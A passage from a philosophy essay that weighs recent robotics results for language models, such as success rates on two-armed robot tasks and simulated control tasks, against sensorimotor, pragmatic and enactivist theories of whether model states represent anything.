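Models are also quickly getting better at controlling real robots. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), reports tests by the robotics company XDOF on two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

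A model that succeeds in an unfamiliar room is doing more than continuing a familiar pattern. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that models can respond to their own failures. In simple control tasks with a clear end, such as balancing a pendulum, most older and newer models did about equally well on their first attempt, but the newer ones improved much more on later attempts, after seeing what had gone wrong. This counts against the claim that such systems cannot adjust when their first approach fails. They are still far from reliable. When invisible walls blocked the way to a visible goal, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15 per cent and its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, only 3 per cent.

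The way these models act is still very unlike the skilled coupling that sensorimotor theorists describe, such as an outfielder watching the ball and adjusting each step. To control a legged robot's joints in real time, a model would have to issue about 83 commands a second, but the models Berman and colleagues tested needed several seconds for each one. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while the model computed, whereas an outfielder has to adjust while the ball is moving. The models did much better when a separate, pretrained network moved the limbs and they only supervised it. When they guided a robot arm directly, the best completed only 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks.

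In Artificial Analysis's test, a model also learned from practice without any change to its network. It kept only the notes and code it had written during practice, and started each scored attempt afresh from those files. A sensorimotor theorist would instead expect practice to change the skill directly. A note that a shelf is a metre high is a description that can be false, so practice here seems to produce more descriptions rather than do away with them.

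On Williams's account, acting matters a great deal because it ties success to something outside text. If a model's task is to put a box on a shelf, its success depends on where the box ends up, not on what people usually write about boxes. If one of the model's internal states matches the height of the shelf, and the box falls when researchers disturb that match, there is strong reason to think the state is about the shelf. But a high success rate alone doesn't identify such a state, so researchers would still have to find it and intervene on it.

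A defender of pragmatic representations should also welcome experiments with robots, since a body gives a model something definite to be right or wrong about. In one of Berman and colleagues' tasks, a robot must pass through gaps of different widths, and a model can control it well only by taking account of the robot's size. But the relevant state may be outside the language model. If a pretrained network shapes the hand to fit a mug, that network may contain the state that represents the mug's width for grasping, while the language model represents only that there is a mug to fetch.

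On Egan's view, a model with a new body has a new ability that needs explaining, which may be a reason to choose a different gloss for its internal state. "The height of the shelf" may become more useful than "the number after the word *height*". She would still deny that the state has either content apart from someone's explanation.

Letting a language model act does much less to answer the objection about standards of success. A humanoid that drops a dish has failed by the benchmark's criteria, but nothing has gone badly for the language model. *The Problem of Meaning* suggests that a drive to reduce expected free energy might give a machine a standard of its own. It also raises the worry that such a machine would only be a model of an autonomous agent, and that real autonomy might require a material body.

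Hutto and Myin hold that content arises from shared practices with public symbols, and language models learn from the products of those practices. So if anything could give a machine's states content on their account, learning to take part in conversations might do more than learning a physical skill such as loading a dishwasher. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that today's models do not take part in the required sense. To make a claim is to accept a commitment that others can challenge and hold the speaker to, and in conversations with a language model only the people accept such commitments. Fenoglio shares Brooks's doubts about inner representation but does not think a body would help, because engineers can build embodied skill into a machine, whereas its standing in a practice has to come from the other participants. On this view, a model that invents a fact has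 produced a sentence that nobody is entitled to assert, but it has not itself made a mistake.

This may be right about assertions, but it doesn't settle what the Texas features represent. A frog makes no commitments either, but teleological theorists have reasons to say its brain can be wrong about a fly.
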